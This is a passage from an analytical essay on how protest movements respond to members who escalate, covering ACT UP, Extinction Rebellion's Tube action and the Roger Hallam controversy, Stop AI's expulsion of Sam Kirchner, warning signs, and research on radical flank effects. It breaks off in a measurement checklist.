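Tom Keane, a former altar boy, went first. He told the priest that opposing safe-sex education was murder, crushed the wafer, dropped it and lay down on the floor. The priest stepped over him and carried on.

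Police arrested 111 people that day, 53 of them inside the church, but Keane's act drew more attention than anything else. As people retold the story, some claimed that he had spat the wafer out, which he denied in his oral history interview. POZ names a second man, the gallery owner John Wessel, who broke a wafer and threw it over the worshippers.

Keane's group had agreed to make statements but had let each person choose how, so he probably decided on his own to crush the wafer. He hurt nobody, and an ordinary ban on violence would not have covered what he did. But Catholics believe the consecrated wafer is the body of Christ, so many would have found the act more shocking than a broken window.

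The protest brought ACT UP its first worldwide attention and the president's condemnation. Some participants still stood by it decades later. In December 2019 Michael Petrelis, one of the 111, returned to the cathedral with other veterans to tell the Church to stay out of public health, as Gay City News reported in *ACT UP Returns to St. Patrick’s Cathedral 30 Years Later*.

ACT UP would have had trouble justifying Keane's expulsion, since he had broken no clear rule. It could have announced that what he did with the wafer was his own idea, but few people would have remembered the correction. The best chance to influence him came during the planning, when a friend could have asked what he meant to do at the altar.

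### The London Underground

The planners of the October 2019 Tube action announced it in advance, which gave Extinction Rebellion two days to respond. Some planners withdrew after hearing the objections, so persuasion partly worked.

Reports of the internal poll differ slightly. Left Foot Forward put outright opposition at 73%. Carbon Brief's *Climate-change protesters disrupt London rush hour* quotes The Independent's figures, in which 72% of more than 3,800 respondents were opposed outright and another 14% were opposed if people might be blocked underground. By these figures, about 86% opposed an action that carried that risk. The two reports probably describe the same poll at different times.

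On the Tuesday before the action, XR published a statement that explained the plan sympathetically and compared it to a strike, Left Foot Forward reported. XR did not disown the action before it happened, though the movement's Political Strategy group had unanimously advised against it. Rupert Read, a philosopher and XR spokesperson who belonged to that group, recalls in *Extinction Rebellion: Insights from the Inside* (2020) that the national media team went on praising the action even after it had gone wrong.

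At the time, Read wrote in a Facebook post for his friends that XR should have disowned the action the day before but did not seem to have a process for doing so. Someone copied the post to Twitter, where it became a kind of unofficial disavowal. Read writes that most of the responses were positive, but a minority of activists considered it treachery. If XR had decided beforehand who could disown an action, Read would not have had to take the blame for doing it.

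Police arrested eight people, and five soon faced charges. One activist had kicked out at the people pulling him off the train, which Read called understandable but "not nonviolent". In the first week of October, 37% of Britons supported XR's actions to some extent, according to YouGov. After Canning Town, Britons sympathized more with the delayed commuters than with the activists. YouGov asked different questions in the two polls, so the results don't show how much support XR lost.

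The backlash to the Tube action may have restrained other planners more than any internal sanction could have. According to Left Foot Forward, activists who had planned to shut down Gatwick Airport the same day cancelled because of it.

Some members doubted that the Tube group was independent. In an online discussion, *What have you learned from the Canning Town action?*, one alleged that XR had pretended affinity groups were responsible so that it could ignore its members' opinion. According to Read, the plan was based on an earlier one that XR had decided not to carry out. This suggests some shared history but doesn't prove the allegation.

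Read later met several of the Tube activists. He says he gets on very well with them and that most now agree the action was a strategic error. Expelling them might have made those conversations much harder.

A process for disowning actions could be simple. XR could have chosen five people from different teams and let any three of them publish a prepared statement on the national website, after giving the action's planners a few hours to respond. The statement would only need to say that XR's national teams opposed the action and had no part in it. This would not have stopped protesters from blocking the trains, but reporters would have known on Wednesday what the national teams thought.

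### Roger Hallam and the Holocaust

On 20 November 2019, the German newspaper Die Zeit quoted Roger Hallam, one of XR's founders, calling the Holocaust "just another f--kery in human history". XR Germany said he had broken XR's principles and was "no longer welcome at XR Germany", according to The Local's *Extinction Rebellion Germany distances itself from founder after Holocaust comment* (2019).

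Extinction Rebellion UK (2019) also denounced Hallam's remarks unreservedly, but it opened a conflict process before deciding what to do about him. According to The Independent, it told reporters that it preferred "restorative outcomes" but that exclusion was sometimes necessary. DW's *Extinction Rebellion founder 'sorry' for Holocaust remarks* (2019) reports that Hallam apologized the next day for his words and the hurt they had caused.

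A restorative process brings someone who has caused harm together with people who suffered it, in the hope that the person will understand the harm and make amends. Four Extinction Rebellion (XR) UK teams guided the one concerning Roger Hallam. XR UK's *Update on process regarding Roger Hallam* (2019) gives 16 December as their target for finishing the first significant part. On 15 December, eleven people representing eight groups, including XR Germany and XR Jews, met in Bristol with an independent facilitator. They did not agree on what should happen next, according to XR UK's *3rd Progress Update*.

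The fullest account of the process is the final report of a project group at Extinction Rebellion Germany, which was a party to the dispute.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 December 2019 | Hallam publishes eight personal commitments. He will pause his contact with the media and will not act as an XR spokesperson until he has completed training that covers antisemitism. |
| 17 January 2020 | He speaks in Zurich, with XR's logo behind him, without telling XR Switzerland. |
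| 18 January | The Times quotes him talking about putting a bullet in the head of climate deniers. He later calls this a sociological observation. |
| 27 January | XR Jews and another group leave the process. |
| 31 January | XR UK's press and spokespeople teams ask him to step back for three months. |
| 17 February | He refuses. |
| 21 February | The facilitators declare that the process has failed. |
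| 3 March | He asks XR Germany to add his right to speak "the truth as he sees it" to a separate agreement. XR Germany ends the negotiations. |

Hallam complained that journalists had distorted his views. XR Germany's group rejected this defence after reading transcripts of two later interviews and speaking to the Die Zeit journalist. One conversation remains in dispute because Hallam claimed he had not known he was talking to a Swiss journalist.

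XR Germany's announcement was quick and clear, but it applied only in Germany. XR UK's process took 93 days from the interview to the declaration of failure. It depended on the cooperation of a man who still thought he was mostly right, and nobody had agreed what would happen if he broke his commitments. Three facilitators left without warning, and a confidentiality agreement made it hard for the German delegates to consult the people they represented.

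The teams that controlled something Hallam needed had more influence. The press team could offer reporters other speakers, and XR UK refused to pay for his US speaking tour. Mediation would have been safer if XR had set a deadline for it and kept Hallam off XR's platforms until mediation ended.

But no team could take the title of co-founder away from Hallam, because he had helped found XR. He insisted that he spoke only as a private person, a "simple farmer", while the publicity for his tour introduced him as XR's co-founder. In February 2020, activists in several countries signed an open letter asking all the founders to stop using the title. Morgan (2026) still introduced Hallam to UnHerd's readers as the founder of Extinction Rebellion.

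A year after the interview, XR's international team announced that Hallam had no formal role in XR UK and would have none in its own work. Extinction Rebellion's *XR Global support statement on Roger Hallam* (2020) reported that thousands of activists had left the team's online platforms after the Holocaust remarks, the first decline since the team set them up. It also reported that the band Radiohead, a major donor, had indicated that it would stop giving money. The team had a reason to stress the damage, because it was explaining why it wanted to distance itself from Hallam. Still, the timing makes his remarks the most likely cause of the departures. The Tube action may also have contributed in Britain.

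### Sam Kirchner and Stop AI

Stop AI acted much faster in November 2025, when its members feared that co-founder Sam Kirchner might hurt someone. Most of what the public knows about that week comes from his former colleagues. Kirchner disappeared without publicly giving his side, so their allegations remain untested.

Kirchner allegedly assaulted Matthew Hall, known as Yakko, who had become Stop AI's leader on 28 October. Hall wanted a more hopeful message than Kirchner did. The timeline draws on accounts by Hall and fellow organizer Wynd Kaufmyn, Stop AI's public statement, and a report by the technology magazine WIRED.

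| Date | Reported events | Who reported them |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday 16 November | Kirchner argues with colleagues about the wording for a protest, and the meeting breaks down. That evening he asks Hall for access to the group's money. Hall refuses, and Kirchner allegedly punches him several times in the head. | Hall, with Kaufmyn confirming the argument and a hospital visit |
| Monday 17 November | Kirchner apologizes but allegedly tells Hall that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". Members phone the San Francisco police, and nothing comes of the call. | Hall and Kaufmyn |
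| Tuesday 18 to Thursday 20 November | The group handles the matter privately. It is still in contact with Kirchner on Thursday evening. | Hall, Kaufmyn and Stop AI |
| Friday 21 November | Shortly before 4 a.m., Kirchner posts that he is no longer part of Stop AI. Members find his home in West Oakland unlocked and empty, and they alert the police and AI companies. Just before 11 a.m., police receive an emergency call about a man making threats near OpenAI's offices. OpenAI tells employees there to stay inside. | Kirchner, Stop AI and WIRED |
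| Saturday 22 November | Stop AI announces that it has expelled Kirchner and disavows his actions. | Stop AI |

The accounts differ on a few details. According to Stop AI's statement, Kirchner accepted responsibility on the day of the assault, while Hall described him as apologetic on the Monday. Kirchner also missed a court hearing that week over an earlier protest, which added to his colleagues' worry.

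Reports about a weapon vary more. Stop AI said that the victim feared Kirchner might get a weapon, but that the group did not believe he had one or the means to get one. City Journal, a conservative magazine, wrote that he had wanted to buy one with the group's money, which goes beyond Stop AI's statement.

According to a police radio recording, he might already have bought weapons. Goldman says callers told the police he had threatened to "murder people". The headline of Futurism's *Anti-AI Activist on the Run* called him armed and dangerous. Stop AI knew of no specific threat, and a senior member of OpenAI's security team told staff there was no sign of an active one.

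Police were still looking for Kirchner in early December, according to Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*. He had left his phone and laptop behind, but his bicycle and camping gear were gone, and some colleagues thought he was probably camping. He was still missing in April 2026. In a July article in Hebrew for the Israeli news site Ynet, Raphael Kahan (2026) described the disappearance of a leading anti-AI activist as a mystery that raised fears of violence.

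Stop AI got several important things right. Hall refused to give money to someone who was frightening him. Without waiting for proof of a plot, the group called the police, even though its members routinely risk arrest themselves, and told the companies when it lost track of Kirchner.

With hindsight, Stop AI might have warned the companies' security teams on the Monday. By then, colleagues knew of an alleged assault and a statement rejecting nonviolence, and Hall feared that Kirchner might turn to a weapon next. But Kirchner had apologized and was still talking to them, and a wider warning might have ended that contact. A private message to security staff would have been a reasonable compromise, because it would have let the companies prepare without putting his name in the news.

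In the public statement, the group also told Kirchner that it cared about him and that, as far as it knew, he had not "crossed a line you can't come back from". This gave him a reason to get in touch. But the message to him ended with a promise that Stop AI would never pause and would win, which one reader criticized as inappropriate when hundreds of people were afraid of being attacked. A statement about a possible danger should leave out slogans.

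### What expulsion does to the person

Expelling a member protects a movement's name because the remaining members can truthfully say that the person no longer represents them. But it also separates the person from the people most likely to notice a change in them and talk them out of violence. If several people leave together, they may form a group in which hardly anyone objects to more drastic tactics.

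PauseAI's break with Stop AI's future founders shows both effects. Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter met through PauseAI and wanted to block the doors of AI companies. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, told Goldman, "I kicked them out." The two men founded Stop AI in 2024 and soon began using the tactic PauseAI had forbidden.

The removal protected PauseAI's name. When OpenAI locked down its offices in 2025, PauseAI US could point out that it had not worked with Stop AI since that group began. The separation was less obvious to outsiders, partly because the names are similar. In April 2026, Goldman still had to explain the difference to Fortune's readers.

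The removal also helped create a more radical group, at least in its willingness to break the law. The removal is much harder to link to Kirchner's alleged turn against nonviolence, which came well over a year later, after a different quarrel. He had been organizing protests under another name, No AGI, before Stop AI existed. If PauseAI had kept him, he might have moderated his views or blocked doors in PauseAI's name.

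Stop AI restrained him for a while too. Its members argued with him about his message, and Hall kept the money from him. When he left Stop AI, he lost a second set of colleagues who could disagree with him. A person who moves from a large group to a small one and then to acting alone has fewer people around at each step to notice that something is wrong.

Reichstadter did not turn violent after his departure from Stop AI, though acting independently made him harder for any group to control. According to Morgan, he left in August 2025 amid internal disputes, but Stop AI later claimed to have removed him. On 1 September he began a 30-day hunger strike outside the offices of the AI company Anthropic. He kept recruiting people for nonviolent protest, and in December he was in jail again for allegedly defying a court order to stay away from OpenAI.

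The groups that grew out of XR also became more disruptive without giving up nonviolence. Heathrow Pause planned to fly drones near an airport. Hallam later helped found Insulate Britain and Just Stop Oil, which blocked motorways and other roads. In February 2026 he announced Pull the Plug, a British campaign to give ordinary people a say in how AI is used.

These groups are an imperfect test of expulsion, because XR never formally expelled Hallam from the whole movement and some of the groups' founders just wanted a new campaign. But they suggest that a split often leads to more disruption and only rarely to violence. A new name also helps the old movement, since XR did not have to answer for every road that Just Stop Oil blocked.

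Splits can harm a movement even when the new group is no more radical. XR's international team blamed Hallam for helping to set up a rival network, XR America, which worsened existing conflicts in the United States. The Latin American groups then cut their ties with the international team.

A group can reduce the risks by ending someone's role without ending every friendship. It can take back the passwords and announce the expulsion while one or two trusted friends stay in touch. These friends should explain what would have to change before the person could return, and help the person find professional support if they seem to be in crisis. The friends also need permission to break a confidence. Losing contact with Kirchner prompted the wider warnings, and it would be sensible for other groups to warn people more widely if they lose contact with someone after a serious incident.

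### Warning signs

Threat assessment means judging whether a particular person is moving towards an attack. In 2012 the psychologist J. Reid Meloy and colleagues proposed eight warning behaviours, including an increasingly obsessive focus on a person or cause, a first act of violence, telling others about a plan to do harm, and signs that someone sees no alternative to violence. Kirchner's colleagues described an alleged assault, a loss of faith in nonviolence, and his constant fear that AI would kill his sister.

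Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert studied 119 lone-actor terrorists for *Bombing Alone* (2014) and found that about 64% had told family or friends they intended to take part in terrorism. Movements therefore have good reason to make it easy for members to report what they hear.

But the study started with known terrorists and looked back, so it cannot show how many other people make similar remarks and never hurt anyone. General profiles have the same problem. City Journal warned about disaffected young people who are consumed by abstract risks, convinced of their own righteousness and surrounded by others who keep raising the moral stakes, a description that also fits many peaceful activists.

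Specific behaviour, such as looking for a weapon or for an executive's home address, is a more useful warning sign than despair about the future because it is much rarer and easier to describe to the police. Sudden changes also matter more than a person's usual manner, since someone who has always been intense may be no more dangerous than before.

### Provocateurs and undercover police

A person who proposes violence may be working for the police. Mark Kennedy, a British officer, spent about seven years undercover among environmental activists before they exposed him in 2010. The next year the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of 20 people who had planned to occupy a coal-fired power station, because prosecutors had not disclosed his secret recordings. The judges said he was arguably an agent provocateur.

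Suspicion can do a lot of damage too. After the Tube action, a reader of Left Foot Forward asked whether the activists might have been provocateurs. But XR had described them as members of its movement, and their group had existed for nearly a year, according to Dazed. False accusations of spying drive away volunteers and can give a movement an excuse not to examine its mistakes.

Members should refuse any proposal to attack someone, and report it, whoever makes it. They rarely need to know whether that person is a spy, because if they refuse, a sincere extremist loses a possible helper and an undercover officer can record only that they refused.

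Simple controls on money and accounts also help. If two people have to approve every payment, neither a spy nor an angry founder can easily buy something dangerous with the group's funds. Hall's refusal to release money shows why these controls are worth arranging before a crisis, preferably in a way that leaves nobody to face the angry person alone.

### Why screening everyone fails

Some organizers will want to screen all their supporters for signs of danger. The difficulty is that dangerous people are so rare that even a very good test would mostly flag harmless ones. Suppose that a movement has 50,000 people, 5 of whom are dangerous, and a test that catches 90% of dangerous people and wrongly flags 1% of the others. On average:

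- dangerous people flagged: 5 × 0.9 = 4.5
- harmless people flagged: 49,995 × 0.01 ≈ 500
- total flagged: about 504

Only 4 or 5 of the 504 people flagged would be dangerous, or fewer than 1 in 100. Talking to each person for two hours would take organizers about 1,000 hours, or 25 weeks of full-time work. Even then, there would be a 41% chance that the test had missed at least one of the five dangerous people. For half of the people flagged to be dangerous, the test could wrongly flag only about one in 11,000 harmless people.

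No test for activists is nearly this accurate. The man arrested over the April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's chat server, and none contained an explicit call to violence, according to PauseAI. A moderator who flagged everyone with similar messages would probably have flagged a large share of the server's members.

The same test becomes much more useful if organizers apply it only after a serious incident. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 people have each assaulted a colleague and rejected nonviolence, and that 10 of them are dangerous. The test would flag 9 of the 10 and about 1 of the other 90, so about nine in ten of those flagged would be dangerous. This is why a report about something a person has done deserves far more attention than a score based on their opinions.

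A warning can be justified even if an attack is unlikely. If there is a 5% chance that someone will attempt murder, telling security staff is a small precaution. But it would be a poor reason to publicly denounce that person as a would-be murderer, because the accusation would be false 19 times out of 20. The group should pass on what people saw and heard, say what it doesn't know, and leave the diagnosis to professionals.

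Other precautions apply to everyone, so nobody has to predict who is dangerous or feel singled out. PauseAI US checks the signs at its protests and turns away those with words or images, such as blood, that could suggest violence. It also assigns a volunteer to keep the pavement clear.

For anything more serious, each chapter could name two people to take reports, at least one from outside the leaders' circle of friends. Members should be able to reach these people the same day and know that they will write down exactly what someone said or did. But anyone who hears of a weapon, a chosen target or a date should phone the police first and tell the chapter afterwards.

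## Judging whether escalation by others helps or harms the movement

Training, sanctions and warnings will not stop every drastic act, so organizers also need to judge how such acts affect the rest of the movement. Some activists welcome them because they think a smashed window makes a peaceful march look reasonable. Others expect the public to blame everyone who marches. The radical flank effect is sociologists' term for the effect of a cause's more radical groups on its more moderate ones. It is positive if the moderates gain and negative if they lose.

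### Haines and the funding of civil rights

The American sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term while studying the civil rights movement of the 1950s and 1960s. Many people believed that radical Black activists had done the movement more harm than good. Mary Nell Morgan (1990) explains in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* that Haines tested this by examining "exogenous income", his name for money the movement received from outside sources such as churches, labour unions, foundations, corporations and the government.

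Haines studied donations to seven major civil rights organizations, according to NationofChange's *Radical tactics are likely to help the climate movement, not hurt it* (2022). He found that white donors gave more to moderate organizations as other activists became more militant, according to a summary by Social Change Lab, a British group that researches protest. If the radicals had caused a white backlash, the moderates should have lost outside support.

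"Radical" is a relative term. Social Change Lab's summary counts Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference as radical compared with the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP). The Black Power movement and the urban riots of the later 1960s were far more radical than either.

Chenoweth and Schock (2015), in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*, object that Haines judged the overall effect of violence by funding and support. Donations help a movement, but it can raise more money and still fail to achieve its political goals.

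Haines's donors could also choose which organization got their money. Someone alarmed by a riot could give to the NAACP, for example. An XR supporter who disliked the 2019 Tube action had no equally clear way to back the majority that had opposed it.

### How radicals can help or harm moderates

Chenoweth and Schock collected the mechanisms other researchers had proposed. The table lists five of them, and the last column contains inferences about how an open name would change each one.

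| Mechanism | What happens | Likely effect of an open name |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Moderates look reasonable beside the radicals and gain support | Weaker, because people may see only one group |
| Bargaining pressure | Officials facing a crisis settle with the moderates | Weaker, because nobody can promise that the others will stop |
| Guilt by association | People blame the whole movement for what the radicals did | Stronger, because everyone uses the same logo |
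| Lost participation | People stay away because protesting seems riskier | Stronger, because newcomers can't tell which kind of protest they are joining |
| Justified repression | The government cracks down on all protesters | Stronger if officials treat everyone with the name alike |

Jo Freeman, who wrote the essay on structurelessness, argued in 1975 that radical women's groups had strengthened the bargaining position of the mainstream National Organization for Women. But officials have less reason to settle with moderates who can't deliver anything in return. A concession to XR's national teams, for example, would not have stopped the Tube group from acting.

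Moderates can also gain by distancing themselves from radicals. Chenoweth and Schock report research on the Texas women's movement that found moderates won a hearing from politicians partly by publicly separating themselves from radicals. Rohlinger found that moderate organizations in the American anti-abortion movement could benefit from other groups' extreme rhetoric, but had to distance themselves once those groups used violence.

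Violence by protesters can also reduce sympathy for a movement when the police attack it. If officers beat people who are sitting peacefully, the outraged public may turn against the government, an effect scholars call backfire. Backfire is less likely if someone in the crowd has thrown a bottle. Harsher policing may then make the next protest harder to keep peaceful, since Pinckney found that discipline falls after sustained repression.

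### Experiments with news reports and invented groups

Psychologists and sociologists have tested some of these mechanisms by giving people different descriptions of a protest. In *Does Violent Protest Backfire?* (2018), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg asked 800 people recruited online to read one of four news reports about a white nationalist rally and an anti-racist counter-protest. The reports described violence by neither side, by the white nationalists, by the anti-racists, or by both.

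When only the anti-racists were violent, readers thought them less reasonable, identified with them less and supported them less, and support for the white nationalists rose. When only the white nationalists were violent, they lost no support overall, apparently because most readers already thought so badly of them. They did lose support among Republicans, who had thought less badly of them. Willer told Stanford News (2018) that the results fit other research on violent activism, but that protesters can't always avoid violence, for example in self-defence.

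*The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on "extreme" protest, defined to include highly disruptive actions as well as harmful ones. The experiments had 3,399 participants in total, according to the psychology site Psyciencia. Extreme actions reduced support for the movement in all six experiments and for its central cause in five, mainly because people identified less with the protesters. The dilemma is that the same actions can attract attention and put pressure on institutions.

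An early version of *Extreme protest tactics reduce popular support for social movements* also found that activists were willing to use extreme tactics because they believed these would win over the public. This suggests that ordinary activists, not just the most optimistic planners, may overestimate popular support.

Those experiments measured what people thought of the protesters who escalated. For *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Simpson, Willer and Feinberg instead measured support for a moderate group. They described two groups from the same movement, one after the other, varying the aims and tactics of one and always describing the moderate group in the same words. Any change in support for the moderate group therefore had to come from the description of the other group.

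In the first experiment, 1,116 people read about animal rights groups. Depending on the version they read, one group either held marches and teach-ins or used radical tactics, such as blocking traffic and pouring blood and entrails over meat delivery trucks. In the radical version, some of its activists also advocated violence against farmers. In the second experiment, 1,656 people read about climate groups, and the radicals damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

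| What participants rated | When the varied group was moderate in its tactics | When it was radical in its tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the moderate animal rights group, on a 7-point scale | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Support for the varied animal rights group itself, on the same scale | 3.94 | 2.99 |
| Support for the moderate climate group, on a wider scale | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Willingness to act for the moderate climate group, on the wider scale | 48.9 | 53.1 |

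In both experiments, support for the moderates rose by about 0.14 standard deviations, a small effect by the usual conventions. In the first experiment, the radicals lost about four times as much support because of their tactics as the moderates gained.

Unlike radical tactics, radical aims did not reliably raise or lower support for the moderate group, even though a group that wanted to end all use of animal products was much less popular than one that wanted better farms. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public trusts actions more than mission statements. They also found no sign that radical tactics reduced support for the wider cause, or that their effect on support for the moderate group depended on a participant's political party.

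The researchers acknowledge that their design probably favoured contrast, because participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other. Someone who hears about a riot and, two months later, a peaceful march may remember only that animal rights activists are violent.

### Surveys around real protests

A riot in Barcelona provided a test outside the laboratory. Spain's 15-M movement, whose supporters were known as the indignados, began in May 2011 with mostly nonviolent occupations of city squares. It soon split into many local groups, including one in the Gràcia district that met in a former bank occupied by squatters. Police evicted the squatters on 23 May 2016, and the protests that followed turned into several nights of burning barricades, property destruction and clashes with police.

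Interviewers happened to be surveying 1,500 residents face to face when the riots broke out. In *'If a Fight Starts, Watch the Crowd'*, Muñoz and Anduiza (2019) compared the people interviewed before the riots with those interviewed after. Support for 15-M was 65% among the 649 people who answered beforehand and 55% among the 524 who answered afterwards. After adjusting for differences between the two groups, such as age and past vote, they estimated the drop at about 12 percentage points.

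The loss was smallest, at about 7 points, among the movement's core supporters, as identified by past vote. It was about 13 points among voters for parties on the right, and between 15 and 16 among both weak supporters and people who had not voted for any party. Organizers who judge the damage by talking to other activists will therefore tend to underestimate it.

Muñoz and Anduiza could not separate the effect of the riots from that of everything that came with them, including the eviction, the police response and politicians' statements. They did check support for other movements, and it changed only for the one most closely related to 15-M, which suggests that a different name gives only partial protection.

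In November 2022, Just Stop Oil spent a week stopping traffic on the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing onto the gantries above it. Social Change Lab studied this nonviolent disruption. The lab knew the dates in advance, so it had the polling company YouGov survey people just before the campaign and again just after it. Of the 1,741 people in the first survey, 1,415 also answered the second. Ostarek and colleagues published the study in a journal in 2024.

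Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. An international climate summit was in the news at the same time and could also have raised support, so the size of the rise doesn't measure the radical flank effect. Better evidence for the effect is that people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, by 0.09 points on the survey's scale for each extra point of awareness.

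Average awareness rose by 0.21 points. Even if the link is entirely causal, it would account for a rise of only about 0.02 points in support (0.21 × 0.09), or about a third of the small actual increase of 0.06. The survey also asked about both groups together, which could have sharpened the contrast between them.

Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was not associated with greater support for climate policies. The estimated association was slightly negative and could easily have been due to chance. There were weak signs of polarization, with people who already disliked moderate climate groups becoming less supportive of climate policies and people who liked them becoming more supportive.

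A longer study covers Just Stop Oil's whole campaign, from 2022 to March 2025, when the group announced it would stop disruptive protests. In *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) combined newspaper coverage with opinion polls. They found no discernible effect on public opinion about climate change or about new oil and gas licences, which the group wanted to ban. Opinion did move against a ban in mid-2023 but later moved back, and they think the government's arguments were a more likely cause of the initial shift than the protests.

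Just Stop Oil itself was very unpopular, with only 16% of the public viewing it favourably. In a small survey of 250 people, 83% had heard of the group, but only 7% could describe its demand reasonably accurately. The group also took attention away from larger protests. In April 2023, Extinction Rebellion held a march in London at least a hundred times the size of Just Stop Oil's largest protest, but newspapers still mentioned Just Stop Oil more often that month.

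The results on repression are more worrying. Politicians cited Just Stop Oil's tactics to justify wider police powers, although public support for tougher laws predated the group. In a 2023 poll, only 29% of people supported prison for nonviolent but disruptive protest in general. The next year, a majority in another poll approved of the harsh sentences that Just Stop Oil activists had received. The questions differed, but the contrast suggests that an unpopular name can make people more willing to punish those who use it. If anyone can use the name, those punished could include people who were not involved in the unpopular actions.

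A recent experiment with real newspaper articles, most of them about Just Stop Oil, gave a more favourable result. Boiled Frogs' *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports that the articles increased policy support but weakened people's identity as environmentalists. The researchers suspect that participants were partly saying they were unlike the activists, rather than that they cared less about the environment.

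### Armed flanks and the 1960s vote

Opinion surveys cannot show whether a movement eventually wins. Chenoweth and Schock compared 106 mostly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence. They checked whether an armed group was active in the same country at the same time, and whether the campaign fully achieved its goal within a year of its peak.

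| Armed group | Campaigns | Fully successful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 60% |
| Any | 48 | 46% |
| From within the campaign | 29 | 41% |
| Separate from the campaign | 19 | 53% |

The 14-point gap between campaigns with and without an armed group could be due to chance (p = 0.136). It remained statistically insignificant when Chenoweth and Schock controlled for other factors, such as how democratic the country was. They found no support for the idea that armed groups help.

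They did find that campaigns with an armed flank had lower turnout, with about 50,000 participants at their peak compared with about 100,000 for the others, in countries of equal population. Since larger campaigns succeeded more often, violence may do harm by discouraging people from joining. The link could also arise because activists take up arms when few people are joining the protests.

Case studies show differences that an average can hide. In the Philippines in the 1980s and in South Africa during the last decade of apartheid, armed groups both helped and hurt unarmed campaigns that eventually won. In Burma in 1988 and in South Africa in the 1950s, the harm outweighed the help, and the campaigns failed.

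Chenoweth and Schock summarize an early version of Omar Wasow's study of how protest affected American elections, which he published in final form in 2020. Wasow used data from thousands of counties in the 1960s and 1970s. People who lived near violent protests became more likely to vote Republican, while frequent nonviolent protest led voters to support Democrats. Violent protest also made more people name "law and order" as the country's top priority, whereas nonviolent protest turned their attention to civil rights. Muñoz and Anduiza add that, according to Wasow's analysis, the violence may have been crucial to the result of the 1968 presidential election.

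### Why the results differ

Haines and Wasow can both be right, even though they studied the same movement and reached opposite conclusions about militancy. A riot could have frightened one white liberal into giving money to the NAACP and another white voter into choosing a Republican. Whether the riot helped depends on whether the movement needed donations more than votes. Organizers who argue about the effects of escalation should first agree on which result they care about.

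Much of the remaining disagreement comes from confusing support for the group that escalates, support for moderate groups, and support for the policy. A headline that a protest "backfired" could refer to any of the three. The group that escalates usually becomes less popular, in experiments and probably in real campaigns. Moderate groups may gain a little support. Support for the policy often barely changes, although five of the six experiments by Feinberg and colleagues found some damage to the cause.

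Violence seems riskier than disruption. The Barcelona riots reduced support for 15-M by about 12 points, while a week of motorway blockades had no clear effect on support for climate policies. But the six experiments included disruptive actions and also found harm, so nonviolent actions can still hurt a movement. Waging Nonviolence (2022), which is broadly favourable to radical tactics, argued that XR's Tube action in a mainly working-class area probably hurt the group's goals, because the ugly videos made climate activists look privileged.

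A study's length also limits which effects it can capture. Two weeks is long enough to measure a rise in support for Friends of the Earth, but far too short for a new protest law or a lost election to follow. According to Chenoweth and Schock, armed flanks may bring short-term political benefits, but their long-term effects are much less predictable.

### Whether the public can tell the groups apart

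People can favourably compare a moderate group with a radical one only if they see two groups. The studies that found a positive effect all met this condition. Haines's donors gave to named organizations, the 2022 experiments described two groups with different names, and the M25 survey had separate questions about Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth. Social Change Lab thinks the effect may work best in large movements where the distinction is clear.

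15-M is closer to a movement with an open name. It had split into local groups, and although the squat had its own name, it hosted one of them. Muñoz and Anduiza argue that politicians and activists may be able to tell moderates from radicals, but the average citizen will probably struggle to. The drop in support for 15-M as a whole fits this argument. So does the smaller drop among core supporters, who would have known more about the factions, although loyalty could also explain it.

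The degree of violence alone does not explain why the results differ. In the 2022 experiment, the fictional climate radicals threw stones and bottles at people's cars, and the moderate group still gained support. The groups' separate identities are a plausible reason the result differed from Barcelona, but an experiment also differs from a riot in many other ways.

None of these researchers tested the idea directly by keeping the tactics the same and varying whether the two groups shared a name. Simpson and colleagues expect the positive effect to shrink, and perhaps reverse, if opponents persuade the public that two factions are one group, but they leave this closely related question to future work. The nearest historical comparison is between campaigns with armed groups from inside the campaign and those with armed groups from outside it. Campaigns with an inside group succeeded less often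 (41% of 29, compared with 53% of 19), but with so few campaigns, the difference could easily be chance.

The first experiment of 2022 gives a rough idea of what confusion could cost. Suppose that everyone who can tell the two groups apart supports the moderates 0.24 points more after the radicals escalate. Suppose also that everyone who can't tell them apart supports the moderates 0.95 points less, which is what the radicals themselves lost. If *q* is the share of people who can tell them apart, the average change in support for the moderates is

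0.24*q* − 0.95(1 − *q*).

This is positive only if *q* is above 0.95 ÷ 1.19, or about 80%. If confused people transfer only half of their disapproval to the moderates, the threshold is about 66%. Both figures are illustrative because nobody measured how much disapproval carries over through a shared name. But they show that moderates may need a large majority of the public to notice the difference. That is a lot to expect, since only 7% of people in a survey could describe Just Stop Oil's demand.

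Even a separate name doesn't fully protect a group from being linked to others' tactics, because opponents have a reason to blur the distinction. In 2023 Grant Shapps, a Conservative minister, called the Labour Party the "political wing of Just Stop Oil", though Labour was one of the best-known organizations in Britain and had an entirely different name. A small chapter that shares a logo with the activists on the evening news is much easier to attack this way.

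Movements concerned with AI cannot simply borrow estimates from climate protest, because fewer people may know the groups or have firm views about their demands. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and concludes that politicizing AI reduces the potential for mobilization. This is a reason to be careful about political conflict, but the experiment did not test protest tactics, so it cannot show whether a radical group would help or harm a moderate one.

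### What to measure after an incident

Berglund and colleagues divide the question of whether a protest was counterproductive into four parts, which also make a useful checklist.

| Question | What a movement could measure |
|---|---|
| Has the public turned against the demand? | Support for the specific policy, without mentioning any group |
| Has the public turned against the movement? | Support for the movement by name, and willingness to attend its events |
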